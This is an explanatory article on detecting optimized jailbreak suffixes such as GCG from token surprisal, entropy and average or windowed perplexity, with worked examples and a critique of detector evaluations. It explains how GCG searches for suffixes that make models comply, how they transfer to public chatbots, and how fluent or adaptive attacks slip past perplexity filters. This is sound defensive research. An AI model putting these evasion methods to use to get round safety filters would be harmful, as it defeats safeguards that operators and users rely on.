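# Detecting optimized jailbreak prompts from token-level statistics

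## Optimized jailbreak prompts and how a language model scores each token

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, wrapping a request in role-play or a persuasive story. Others come from an optimizer, a program that searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when attached to a request. Those strings often look like gibberish. Since 2023, researchers have tried to detect them using the probability a language model gives each piece of text in a prompt and the spread of its predictions just before that piece. A model computes both anyway as it processes a prompt. These detectors need little computation, and the simplest only apply a threshold.

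NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack (one by the system's own user) "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Its taxonomy lists optimization, manual methods, and the use of one model to attack another as ways to write such attacks. Detection depends heavily on the method. Semantic jailbreaks, which work through framing in ordinary language, contain no unusual tokens, and in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) a filter built on token probabilities never fired on them.

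### How an optimizer writes a suffix

This line of work began with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson made public in July 2023. GCG produces an adversarial suffix, a string added after the request. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the work, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, reports that such a suffix significantly raised the likelihood of an affirmative reply to a wide range of queries that models would otherwise refuse.

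The optimizer commonly maximizes the probability that the reply opens with words of agreement. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, so a reply that starts by agreeing tends to go on and comply. GCG swaps tokens in the suffix to raise that probability. It uses the model's gradients (derivatives that estimate how a change at each position would affect the probability) to narrow down which swaps to try. It then tests some of them, keeps the best and repeats. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys later variants, some of which search at random instead of using gradients.

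Optimizing a jailbreak prompt takes a lot of computation because text is discrete. An attack on an image classifier can change every pixel slightly, but an attack on a language model can only replace whole tokens with other tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that attacks such as GCG require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision.

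GCG's objective does not reward readable text. A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, but only a small fraction of them are at all probable at a typical position in ordinary prose. The optimizer picks tokens for their effect on the reply, so they need not be among the probable ones. The result is gibberish, which Jain and colleagues describe as typical of unconstrained attacks. An attacker can add readability to the objective, and the fluent attacks that followed GCG do so.

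A suffix found on one model often works on others. The Carnegie Mellon team optimized suffixes on open models, then used them to induce objectionable output from public chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The suffixes are also improbable under other models, which helps defenders. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) detects GCG suffixes by scoring prompts with the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that runs on an ordinary processor.

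### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A common word tends to be a single token, while a rare word or a misspelling splits into several. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The surprisal of the token that actually occurred is

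$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and every tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3. Papers also call this quantity the negative log-likelihood or, confusingly, token-level perplexity.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it reaches the token. It is the surprisal the model expects at that position, averaged over every token $v$ that could come next:

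$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

Average perplexity condenses a whole prompt of $T$ tokens into one number, the exponential of its mean surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had faced 20 equally probable tokens at every step. The exponential doesn't change rankings, so a threshold on mean surprisal can flag the same prompts as a threshold on perplexity, and many papers use the logarithm. The division by $T$ matters because without it almost any long prompt would look suspicious. Jain and colleagues omit it from one formula for log-perplexity but include it when they define their filter.

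Suppose a model scores the invented sentence "She drank her morning gravel", in which each word is one token. At each of the first four positions, it spreads its probability evenly over the candidates: 20 opening words, then 10 verbs, then 4 words that might follow "drank" and 5 that might follow "her". At the last position, it gives "coffee" a probability of 0.9, "tea" 0.099 and "gravel" 0.001.

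| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| drank | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| her | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| morning | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| gravel | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.33 |

Surprisal equals entropy in the first four rows only because the candidates there are equally probable. In real text, the two differ from token to token. The last entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.099 × 2.313 + 0.001 × 6.908 = 0.33. The mean surprisal of the sentence is 3.04, so its average perplexity is $e^{3.04}$, about 20.9. If the sentence had ended in "coffee", the perplexity would have been 5.4.

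"Gravel" stands out in the surprisal column but much less in the mean, which at 3.04 barely exceeds the surprisal of the harmless "She". "She" scores high only because nothing precedes it. Hu and colleagues' detector often flagged the first token of ordinary text for the same reason, so they removed that token from the calculation. Entropy is low at "gravel" because the model computes it before the word arrives. If the odd word affects entropy at all, it does so at later positions.

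If an optimizer drew each suffix token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected surprisal would be at least ln 50,000, or about 10.8, under any scoring model, because the expected value of $-\ln p$ over uniform draws is smallest when $p$ is itself uniform. Real searches don't draw tokens at random, and a finished suffix can contain tokens that happen to fit. Hu and colleagues nevertheless make nearly the same simplification, treating every suffix token as a uniform draw from the printable tokens.

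Normal text can contain rare words, so high surprisal does not prove an attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may also naturally score high. Measuring surprisal also requires access to the token probabilities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) point out in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that a company running its own model has them, while a customer of a closed service may see only the finished text.

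### Attack, location and harm

To block attacks, a filter only has to classify each prompt as containing an attack or not. Localization goes further and identifies the tokens that belong to the attack, so an operator could remove or inspect a suffix without discarding the rest of the message. Token statistics are relevant to both tasks but not to whether the request is harmful, which is easy to forget when a paper reports that its detector "catches jailbreaks".

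Hu and colleagues' detector gave three plainly worded harmful requests a probability above 0.997 of containing no adversarial text. With suffixes attached to the same requests, the probability fell below $10^{-18}$, though the harm in the requests was unchanged. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trip the filter without a suffix.

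Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that the request in front of a suffix may also be a benign factual question. They use token statistics to choose which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, which then classifies them as harmful or safe. LLaMA Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to check prompts and replies against a safety policy.

### How researchers measure a detector

Most of these detectors give each prompt a score and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. In a test on labeled prompts, each prompt falls into one of four groups: flagged attacks (true positives, TP), flagged benign prompts (false positives, FP), missed attacks (false negatives, FN) and unflagged benign prompts (true negatives, TN). The usual performance measures are ratios of these counts.

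$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, which is what ordinary users would notice. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and in counts it comes to

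$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

True negatives do not appear in this formula, so F1 does not count the benign prompts that a detector correctly leaves alone. On a test of 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5, and an F1 of 200/300, or 0.67, even though its false positive rate is 100%. An F1 of 0.7 on a balanced test is therefore only slightly better than flagging everything, though it will look much more impressive to a reader who takes 0 as the floor.

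Tuning can lead a detector to this behavior. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a classifier's scores carry no information, the threshold that maximizes expected F1 flags every example. Suppose a share $b$ of $n$ prompts are attacks and the detector flags $c$ prompts at random. Expected F1 is then $2cb/(nb+c)$, which increases with $c$. At $c=n$ it reaches $2b/(1+b)$, which is 0.67 when half of the prompts are attacks.

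Attacks make up far less than half of real traffic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tune their thresholds for F1 on a balanced benchmark, but they also built a separate stream in which 4.2% of prompts were attacks, to approximate large deployment logs, where 3% to 10% of inputs are toxic or unsafe. Flagging every prompt in that stream would give an F1 of 0.08. A low attack rate also reduces the precision of a useful detector. For example, a detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 10% of benign prompts would have a precision of 0.89 on a balanced test. In 10,000 prompts with 4.2% attacks, the same detector would flag 336 of the 420 attacks and 958 benign prompts, and its precision would drop to 0.26.

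AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. Google's developer documentation describes the area as the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. If three attacks score 9, 7 and 4 and three benign prompts score 5, 3 and 2, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than benign prompts.

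AUROC depends little on how many attacks and benign prompts a test contains, because it compares them pair by pair. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* found that it stayed mostly flat as the share of positives varied, with small fluctuations when positives were extremely rare. However, AUROC averages over thresholds no operator would choose, including those that would flag half of all benign traffic. Recall at a tolerable false positive rate is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a filter, but papers do not always report it.

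### What the attacker knows

All of these measures depend on which attacks are tested. NIST classifies attackers by their knowledge of a system: a white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. For detection, it helps to consider an attacker's knowledge of the model separately from their knowledge of the detector. GCG needs full access to the model it optimizes on, but its objective doesn't account for filters. A high detection rate against plain GCG suffixes therefore shows only how well a detector works against attacks that don't try to evade it. Adaptive attacks, which optimize using knowledge of the detector, are a much harder test.

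Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard a test a defense should face. Jain and colleagues call white-box robustness an aspirational goal for language models and would focus on attackers who cannot see the detector or the model's parameters. They reason that commercial providers keep those parameters secret, and that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training directly and doesn't need a jailbreak. This describes many real attackers fairly. But they also note that in image classification, attackers had broken the detectors proposed up to then, both with and without access to the detector's weights, so secrecy offers little protection.

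It also matters which detector an attack adapts to. The benchmark of Alshaalan and Rodrigues includes GCG suffixes optimized to get past LLaMA Guard, but not to evade the entropy detector that the benchmark is meant to test. The two researchers acknowledge that adaptive adversaries may try to keep the shift in entropy small.

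## August 2023: filters on average perplexity, and how averaging hides a suffix

The simplest detector computes the average perplexity of a prompt and flags anything above a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas tested this idea in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), within weeks of GCG's release. GCG prompts scored very high, but so did some ordinary ones, so Alon and Kamfonas recommended a small classifier that also uses the prompt's length. A later reproduction found that the link between length and perplexity comes from the averaging itself. Averaging also explains why the detector can miss a suffix attached to a long request.

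### Attacks and benign prompts under GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas scored every prompt with GPT-2. They suggest that it suits the task because its training text came mainly from web pages that people had filtered for quality, so its probabilities roughly reflect human writing.

They ran the public GCG code against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 67 harmful requests, and collected 1,407 prompts. They also took 79 human-written jailbreaks aimed at GPT-4 from a public collection. They labeled prompts by intent, so an attack counted as an attack whether or not it would have worked on a particular model. For comparison they assembled 174,923 benign prompts from seven sources:

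| Source | Content | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tapir | Instructions with their inputs | 116,862 |
| Open-Platypus | Science and reasoning instructions | 24,926 |
| SQuAD-v2 | Passages, each with a question | 11,873 |
| Code search | Instructions about Python code | 10,000 |
| Puffin | Human messages to GPT-4 | 6,994 |
| SuperGLUE (BoolQ) | Passages, each with a yes-or-no question | 3,270 |
| DocRED | Multi-sentence passages | 998 |

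Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and most of the others were above 200. The exceptions scored below 18 because they still contained the repetitive placeholder text from which the search starts, and repetition is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas found that the placeholders did not work as attacks and excluded these prompts.

Most benign prompts in proper English scored far lower than the attacks, but some scored ten times higher. High scores often came from single words and short phrases taken from conversations, particularly those containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or a language other than English. In a five-token message, one improbable token has a fifth of the weight in the average. For some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", the calculation returned no valid number. Such messages make sense as replies, but GPT-2 scored them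 without the conversation around them.

### Adding length with Light-GBM

Length can distinguish the short benign prompts from GCG prompts, which consist of a complete request plus a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens.

They used Light-GBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree divides prompts by thresholds. For example, it might first separate high perplexity from low, then separate long prompts from short within the high group. Together, the trees can mark out a region of almost any shape in the length–perplexity plane, whereas a plain perplexity filter can only divide the plane with one straight line.

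Half of the attacks and 70% of the benign prompts went into training. The researchers split the remainder evenly between a validation set, on which they chose the classifier's cutoff, and a test set. They measured performance with F2, a variant of F1 that favors recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}.$$

A missed attack therefore adds four times as much to the denominator as a false alarm. On the test set, the classifier beat both of the plain thresholds they tried:

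| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2 without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Light-GBM on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best single threshold was 997, and 1,000 gave almost the same score. Light-GBM detected 355 of the 359 genuine GCG prompts in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas write that all its misses were human-written jailbreaks, but their table also lists the four GCG prompts it missed.

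They conclude that a perplexity filter alone would risk a high false positive rate, but they don't report the rate. It can be roughly estimated from the F2 scores, since the test set contained 359 GCG prompts and about 26,000 benign ones, and the human-written jailbreaks fall well below both thresholds. The estimate is 230 to 270 false alarms at a threshold of 400 (about 1% of benign prompts), 20 to 80 at 1,000 (0.1% to 0.3%), and about one for Light-GBM (less than 0.01%).

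Because attacks were rare in this test, as they are in real traffic, even a 1% false-positive rate at the threshold of 400 would have made about four flags in ten false. The higher threshold avoided most of those false alarms but missed between 5% and 10% of the GCG prompts. Using prompt length along with perplexity removed nearly all the false alarms without that loss.

However, Light-GBM's near-perfect result comes from a narrow test. The training and test prompts came from the same seven datasets, and two-thirds of the benign ones came from Tapir alone. Every GCG prompt began with one of the same 67 requests. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that they used only GPT-2 and the default version of the attack, and that data closer to real use would have been better.

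### Human-written jailbreaks and a weaker result on GCG

The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set because their GPT-2 perplexity and length, the two features it uses, are similar to those of benign prompts. The sample is small, but the result agrees with later tests, including the one in *Breaking the Assumptions*, where the perplexity filter missed all 346 successful semantic jailbreaks.

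*SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak defenses, tested a plain perplexity filter against nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B. The filter let through every prompt from eight of them, including human-written jailbreaks and attacks spread over several turns. It let through 62% of the prompts from the ninth, GCG, a far worse result than Alon and Kamfonas obtained against the same attack.

The two filters differed in their scoring model and in how the researchers chose the threshold. *SoK* used Llama-2-7B and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a collection of harmful requests, so a single outlier can push it above the perplexity of many attacks. Alon and Kamfonas instead chose their thresholds using labeled examples of the attack. This gives better detection results, but an operator may not have examples of the next attack.

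In *SoK*, the filter reduced GCG's success rate only from 13% to 10% of requests, because Llama-3-8B already refused most of the prompts that passed the filter. The share of attacks that a filter stops can therefore be quite different from the share of successful attacks that it prevents.

Alon and Kamfonas also discuss earlier work that optimized adversarial text for low perplexity under GPT-2, and concede that their proposal would not apply to a fluent attack whose perplexity matched human writing. Alshaalan and Rodrigues later built a benchmark for this case by choosing benign prompts with the same range of perplexities as fluent attacks. Average perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 on that benchmark, no better than guessing.

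### Why perplexity falls as the prompt gets longer

Alon and Kamfonas plotted length against perplexity for their GCG prompts on logarithmic axes, and the points formed a sloping band, with shorter prompts having higher perplexity. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a course project posted on an online forum, set out to reproduce the plot and explain the slope.

The reproduction used GPT-2, samples from three of the same benign datasets, and the same human-written jailbreaks. For those jailbreaks, the new perplexities typically differed from the originals by only 0.2%. The GCG prompts came from other public datasets but formed the same band at comparable lengths, up to about 60 tokens.

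The explanation starts from the definition of perplexity. Suppose a request has $t_r$ tokens with a mean surprisal of $a_r$, and a suffix has $t_s$ tokens with a mean surprisal of $a_s$. The total surprisal of the prompt is $t_r a_r + t_s a_s$, so

$$\ln \mathrm{PPL} = \frac{t_r a_r + t_s a_s}{t_r + t_s} = a_r + \frac{t_s}{t_r+t_s}\,(a_s - a_r).$$

Log perplexity is thus the average of the two parts' means, weighted by their lengths. As the right-hand form shows, the suffix raises the log perplexity of the request by the gap between the two means, multiplied by the suffix's share of the tokens. If the suffix stays the same size while the request grows, that share shrinks toward zero.

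This equation is exact if $a_s$ is the surprisal of the suffix measured after the request. The post also treats $a_s$ as independent of the request, which assumes that the request barely affects the probabilities of the suffix tokens. The author calls this a big assumption. For instance, a suffix that repeated words from the request would probably be less surprising after that request than on its own. The request needs no similar assumption, because the model scores it before the suffix.

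The author then simulated prompts from four quantities, with some random variation around each:

| | Mean length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 14.5 tokens | 10 |
| Suffix | 28 tokens | 25,000 |

The simulated points fell almost exactly on the real ones. At the mean values, the formula gives a perplexity of about 1,700 for the whole prompt. With the other values held at their means, perplexity drops below 1,000 once the request is longer than 19 tokens. About a tenth of the simulated requests are that long, roughly matching the share of GCG prompts that Alon and Kamfonas found below 1,000.

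A suffix perplexity of 25,000 corresponds to a mean surprisal of 10.1, close to the minimum of 10.8 for random tokens. GPT-2 therefore predicts these suffixes only slightly better than it predicts random tokens.

The sloping band therefore comes mostly from averaging and reveals little about how GCG works. Any block of improbable text of a fairly constant size would produce such a band when attached to requests of varying length. The close match also suggests that the assumption causes little error for GCG suffixes after short requests. It is weaker evidence about long requests, which the simulation did not include. The author also judged the match by eye.

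Some of the GCG prompts in the reproduction were much longer, up to almost 2,000 tokens. Above roughly 200 tokens, they followed a shallower slope. The formula may explain why, since its curve flattens as prompts grow and looks straight only over a short range. Near 1,000 tokens, prompts with a suffix became hard to tell apart from the same prompts with only the placeholder. With the simulation's values, a suffix would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token prompt from 10 to only about 12.

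### The same suffix after a short and a long request

For example, suppose a 20-token suffix that averages 8 nats per token follows a request that averages 3 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of surprisal when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) The request alone has a perplexity of $e^3$, or about 20, whatever its length.

After a 15-token request, the mean surprisal of the whole prompt is

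$$\frac{15 \times 3 + 20 \times 8}{35} = \frac{205}{35} = 5.86,$$

and the perplexity is $e^{5.86}$, or about 350. After a 480-token request, the mean is

$$\frac{480 \times 3 + 20 \times 8}{500} = \frac{1600}{500} = 3.2,$$

and the perplexity is about 24.5.

| Request length | Suffix share of tokens | Mean surprisal | Perplexity with suffix | Perplexity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 57% | 5.86 | 350 | 20 |
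| 60 | 25% | 4.25 | 70 | 20 |
| 180 | 10% | 3.50 | 33 | 20 |
| 480 | 4% | 3.20 | 24.5 | 20 |

The suffix is the same in every row, and each of its tokens is far less probable than a typical request token. But the last row has 24 request tokens for every suffix token.

A perplexity of 24.5 would be normal for a benign prompt. In the forum reproduction, the benign SQuAD prompts mostly ranged from 10 to 90 and were densest between 20 and 50, so a threshold low enough to catch the 500-token prompt would also flag a large share of them. The 15-token case stands out clearly from the SQuAD prompts, but it would still fall below the threshold of 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas. Their suffixes were longer and more surprising than the one here.

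### What length repairs, and what it cannot

Length helps a classifier interpret perplexity. One rare word can give a three-token message a perplexity of 2,000, but a 45-token prompt needs a long run of improbable tokens to reach that value, and ordinary writing seldom contains one. A classifier that uses length can ignore the first prompt and flag the second, which accounts for most of Light-GBM's advantage over a plain threshold.

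Long benign prompts vary less in perplexity than short ones, because averaging over more tokens reduces the effect of individual rare words. In the SQuAD plot, the longest prompts cluster at perplexities of around 30 to 40. In principle, a detector could therefore offset some of the dilution by using a lower threshold for longer prompts, catching a suffix that a fixed threshold would miss.

The gain is limited because the effect of the suffix shrinks too. In the 500-token example, the suffix raises the mean surprisal by 0.2 nats. Benign prompts vary by more than that because of ordinary differences in subject and style. The difference between perplexities of 30 and 40 is 0.29 nats, and between 20 and 50 it is 0.92.

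A second 500-token prompt, with no suffix, could also have a mean surprisal of 3.2 because its subject is slightly technical. It would have the same length and perplexity as the prompt with the suffix, so no classifier that uses only these two features could separate them, however much training data it had. The average discards the order and spread of the surprisals, which is also why a detector built on it can't locate the suffix in a prompt it flags.

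Length also doesn't help a detector that looks for unusual tokens catch human-written jailbreaks. NVIDIA combines length and perplexity differently in NeMo Guardrails, its library of safety checks for applications built on language models. One check in its *Jailbreak Protection* divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. Because high perplexity lowers the score, the check flags long, fluent prompts, and many human-written jailbreaks fit that description. A GCG prompt with a length of 300 and a perplexity of 1,000 would score 0.3, far below the default threshold of 89.79.

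At that threshold, the check caught 31.19% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's mixed dataset and flagged 7.44% of the other prompts. NVIDIA found that many of the false positives resembled system instructions and some were mislabeled. The check is a weak detector that relies mainly on the tendency of people who write jailbreaks to write at length. A user who pastes in a long, well-written document can get the same score.

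Avoiding dilution requires averaging over less text, for example by leaving out text that the attacker could not have written. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a filter that scores only untrusted material, such as an email the model has retrieved, so that the user's instructions and the rest of the conversation do not pull the average down. If the email is long, though, its other text can still dilute a suffix at the end.

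NVIDIA's second check scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately if the prompt has more than 20 words. It caught 49 of 50 GCG prompts with a false positive rate of 0.04%. NVIDIA had set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, which guaranteed 49 detections, so only the false positive rate is informative about performance. That rate is far lower than the first check's, and a long request in the middle of the prompt no longer dilutes the score. NVIDIA warns that both checks produce significantly more false positives on code and non-English text.

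Scoring the two ends of a prompt works only if the attack is at one of them. Windowed perplexity, which Jain and colleagues tested in September 2023, scores short stretches throughout the prompt. The method in the forum post scores each token separately by subtracting the model's entropy from the token's surprisal.

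## September 2023: measuring perplexity in short windows

In September 2023, Jain and colleagues tested a remedy for this dilution. Their windowed filter scores a prompt by its least probable short stretch, so a suffix is still detectable when a long request lowers the average perplexity. They compared it with a filter on average perplexity, and both caught almost every GCG prompt. Both also flagged too many ordinary prompts for a service to refuse every flagged prompt. The filters differed most on prompts that were also optimized for low perplexity. Nearly all of these passed the average filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one.

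### How the filter scores a prompt

The filter starts from the surprisal of every token. Jain and colleagues compute these values with the model they are protecting, so they don't need to run a second one, and call the method a self-perplexity filter. NVIDIA runs its checks with a separate copy of GPT-2 large and measured average delays of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU.

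The filter then cuts the prompt into consecutive chunks of 10 tokens and computes the mean surprisal of each chunk. The highest of these means is the prompt's score. If $C_j$ is the $j$-th chunk and $|C_j|$ is the number of tokens in it, the score is

$$S = \max_j \; \frac{1}{|C_j|} \sum_{t \in C_j} s_t.$$

As with the average filter, the threshold is the highest score among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench. The filter therefore flags a prompt only if it contains a chunk less probable than every chunk in those requests.

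The table gives the mean surprisal, in nats, of each chunk in two invented 40-token prompts. The first prompt is a plain 30-token request followed by a 10-token suffix. The second is a slightly technical question with no attack in it.

| Tokens | Request with suffix | Technical question |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 11–20 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 21–30 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 31–40 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Mean of all 40 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
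| Highest chunk | 8.0 | 4.6 |

Both prompts have the same length and an average perplexity of about 70, but they are easy to tell apart by their highest chunk perplexity. In the first prompt, 30 harmless tokens dilute the suffix's surprisal in the mean but don't affect the maximum.

The advantage grows with the length of the request. In the earlier example, a 20-token suffix followed 480 ordinary tokens, and the mean surprisal was only 3.2. Splitting that prompt into chunks of 10 tokens gives 48 chunks with a mean surprisal near 3 and two near 8, so the prompt's score is still about 8. The highest-scoring chunk also shows roughly where the attack is.

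### Results on five models

Jain and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and tested the filters on those models and three others of similar size. To count false positives, they ran both filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well models follow general requests.

| Model | GCG success with no filter | Ordinary prompts flagged, average filter | Ordinary prompts flagged, windowed filter |
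|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Mean | 52% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

No GCG prompt passed the windowed filter on any model. The filter on average perplexity let through 1% of the prompts on ChatGLM-6B and none on the other models. On ChatGLM-6B and MPT-7B-Chat, few of the blocked prompts would have worked without a filter.

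Both filters were close to perfect, so this test could not show that windows improve detection. It also did not include the conditions in which averaging fails. AdvBench requests are typically a single sentence, and the suffixes were 20 tokens long, so the suffix made up a large share of each prompt. The average filter in *SoK*, with a threshold chosen the same way, did much worse against GCG.

The false positives are a more serious problem. Jain and colleagues report that about one in ten ordinary prompts is wrongly flagged, and write that dropping that many "would be untenable". In a stream where 4.2% of prompts are attacks, about two-thirds of the windowed filter's flags would be false even if it caught every attack.

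The choice of threshold probably explains part of this. The AdvBench requests are short, grammatical and similar to one another, while ordinary instructions vary much more and can be longer. Each additional chunk is another chance to exceed the threshold. The windowed filter's maximum also depends on a single chunk, which may be why it flagged nearly three times as many prompts as the average filter on Guanaco-7B but fewer on ChatGLM-6B.

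Windowing can also flag benign prompts that would pass if the score were averaged over the whole message, because the score doesn't distinguish harmless improbable text from an attack. Suppose a 200-token message averages 3 nats per token except for a 10-token web address that averages 7. The address raises the mean of the whole message only to 3.2, but if it exactly fills one window, that window scores 7.

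Jain and colleagues therefore suggest using the filter to choose which prompts get further treatment or to help identify malicious users, rather than refusing every flagged prompt. For example, another model could paraphrase the prompt, which tends to destroy a suffix. In their tests, paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna-7B and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco-7B. Those rates are close to the 5% and 31% measured for the same harmful requests with no suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of replies to ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%, but most users would not notice if a service paraphrased only flagged prompts.

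### When the optimizer also seeks low perplexity

Jain and colleagues also tested a version of GCG that optimized for both compliance and low perplexity, using 100 AdvBench requests. These prompts almost always passed the average-perplexity filter, but about 20% passed the windowed one. This difference is the paper's best evidence for windows. A prompt with normal average perplexity can still contain an improbable stretch, and the windowed filter rejects a prompt if any stretch is too improbable.

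Passing the filters made the attack much weaker. At the setting that gave these pass rates, Jain and colleagues found it about as effective as sending the harmful request with no suffix. They report the pass rate and the success rate separately, so the share of prompts that both passed the windowed filter and worked is unknown, though it is at most 20%.

A further test with suffixes of three lengths was less reassuring. The attack's average success rate ranged from 32% to 52%, and between 17% and 32% of the prompts passed a 10-token windowed filter. A 52% success rate is well above that of plain requests on either Vicuna-7B or Guanaco-7B, so the attack sometimes remained useful.

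Jain and colleagues attribute the loss of strength to the optimizer, which could not easily find text that was both probable and effective. They would expect an attack on an image classifier to meet two such goals quickly. The windowed filter benefited from a weakness in the 2023 attacks, and the researchers warn that better text optimizers might remove that weakness.

Researchers soon tested windowed perplexity detection against attacks built to produce fluent text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) re-examined the 2023 result and found that attacks adapted to a limit on windowed perplexity could still succeed.

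### Why the best window depends on the attack

A window much longer than the attack still has the original problem, to a lesser degree, because it averages the attack with the ordinary text around it. But a very short window averages so few tokens that a single rare word in a benign prompt can produce a high score.

The next table compares these effects for text that averages 3 nats per token. One prompt is benign but contains a rare name with a surprisal of 11. The other contains a 10-token attack whose tokens each have a surprisal of 8. Since the chunk boundaries are fixed, the attack's score depends on where the attack falls relative to them, so the table gives both the best and the worst case for the detector.

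| Window length | Benign prompt with a rare name | Attack, best alignment | Attack, worst alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 4.25 |
| 40 | 3.2 | 4.25 | 3.6 |

With a window of one token, the benign prompt scores higher than the attack. Longer windows reduce the effect of the rare name, at first without lowering the attack's score. The gap is widest at 10 tokens, the length of the attack, if the chunk boundaries line up with the attack. Beyond that length, even a perfectly placed window includes ordinary text, and the gap narrows.

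Alignment favors somewhat shorter windows. If the attack straddles a boundary evenly, each 10-token chunk contains five attack tokens and five ordinary ones, and the score drops to 5.5. In general, a run of $L$ improbable tokens is certain to fill at least one chunk of length $w$ only if

$$L \ge 2w - 1.$$

The worst case is a run that begins one token after a boundary. Its first $w-1$ tokens share a chunk with ordinary text, so it must be at least $2w-1$ tokens long to fill the next chunk. For 10-token chunks, this minimum is 19 tokens, so a 20-token GCG suffix always fills at least one chunk, but a 10-token suffix may not. Moving the window forward one token at a time would remove the dependence on alignment, but a benign prompt would then have about ten times as many windows that might exceed the threshold.

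Jain and colleagues tested different window lengths against attacks of three lengths and found that the filter's success depended heavily on both window length and attack length. A window of 10 tokens worked best on average, but a defender who expected only one of the attack lengths might have chosen a different window.

Later papers used other window lengths. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* uses windows of eight tokens, and sets both the window length and the threshold using natural text, so that 99.9% of such text passes. Its probabilities come from an n-gram model, which counts how often short sequences of tokens occur in a large collection of text, so a prompt gets the same score whichever language model the filter protects. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used windowed perplexity as a baseline in 2026. The best window length ranged from 1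 to 15 tokens depending on the model, and windows of 20 did consistently worse because they included too much benign text.

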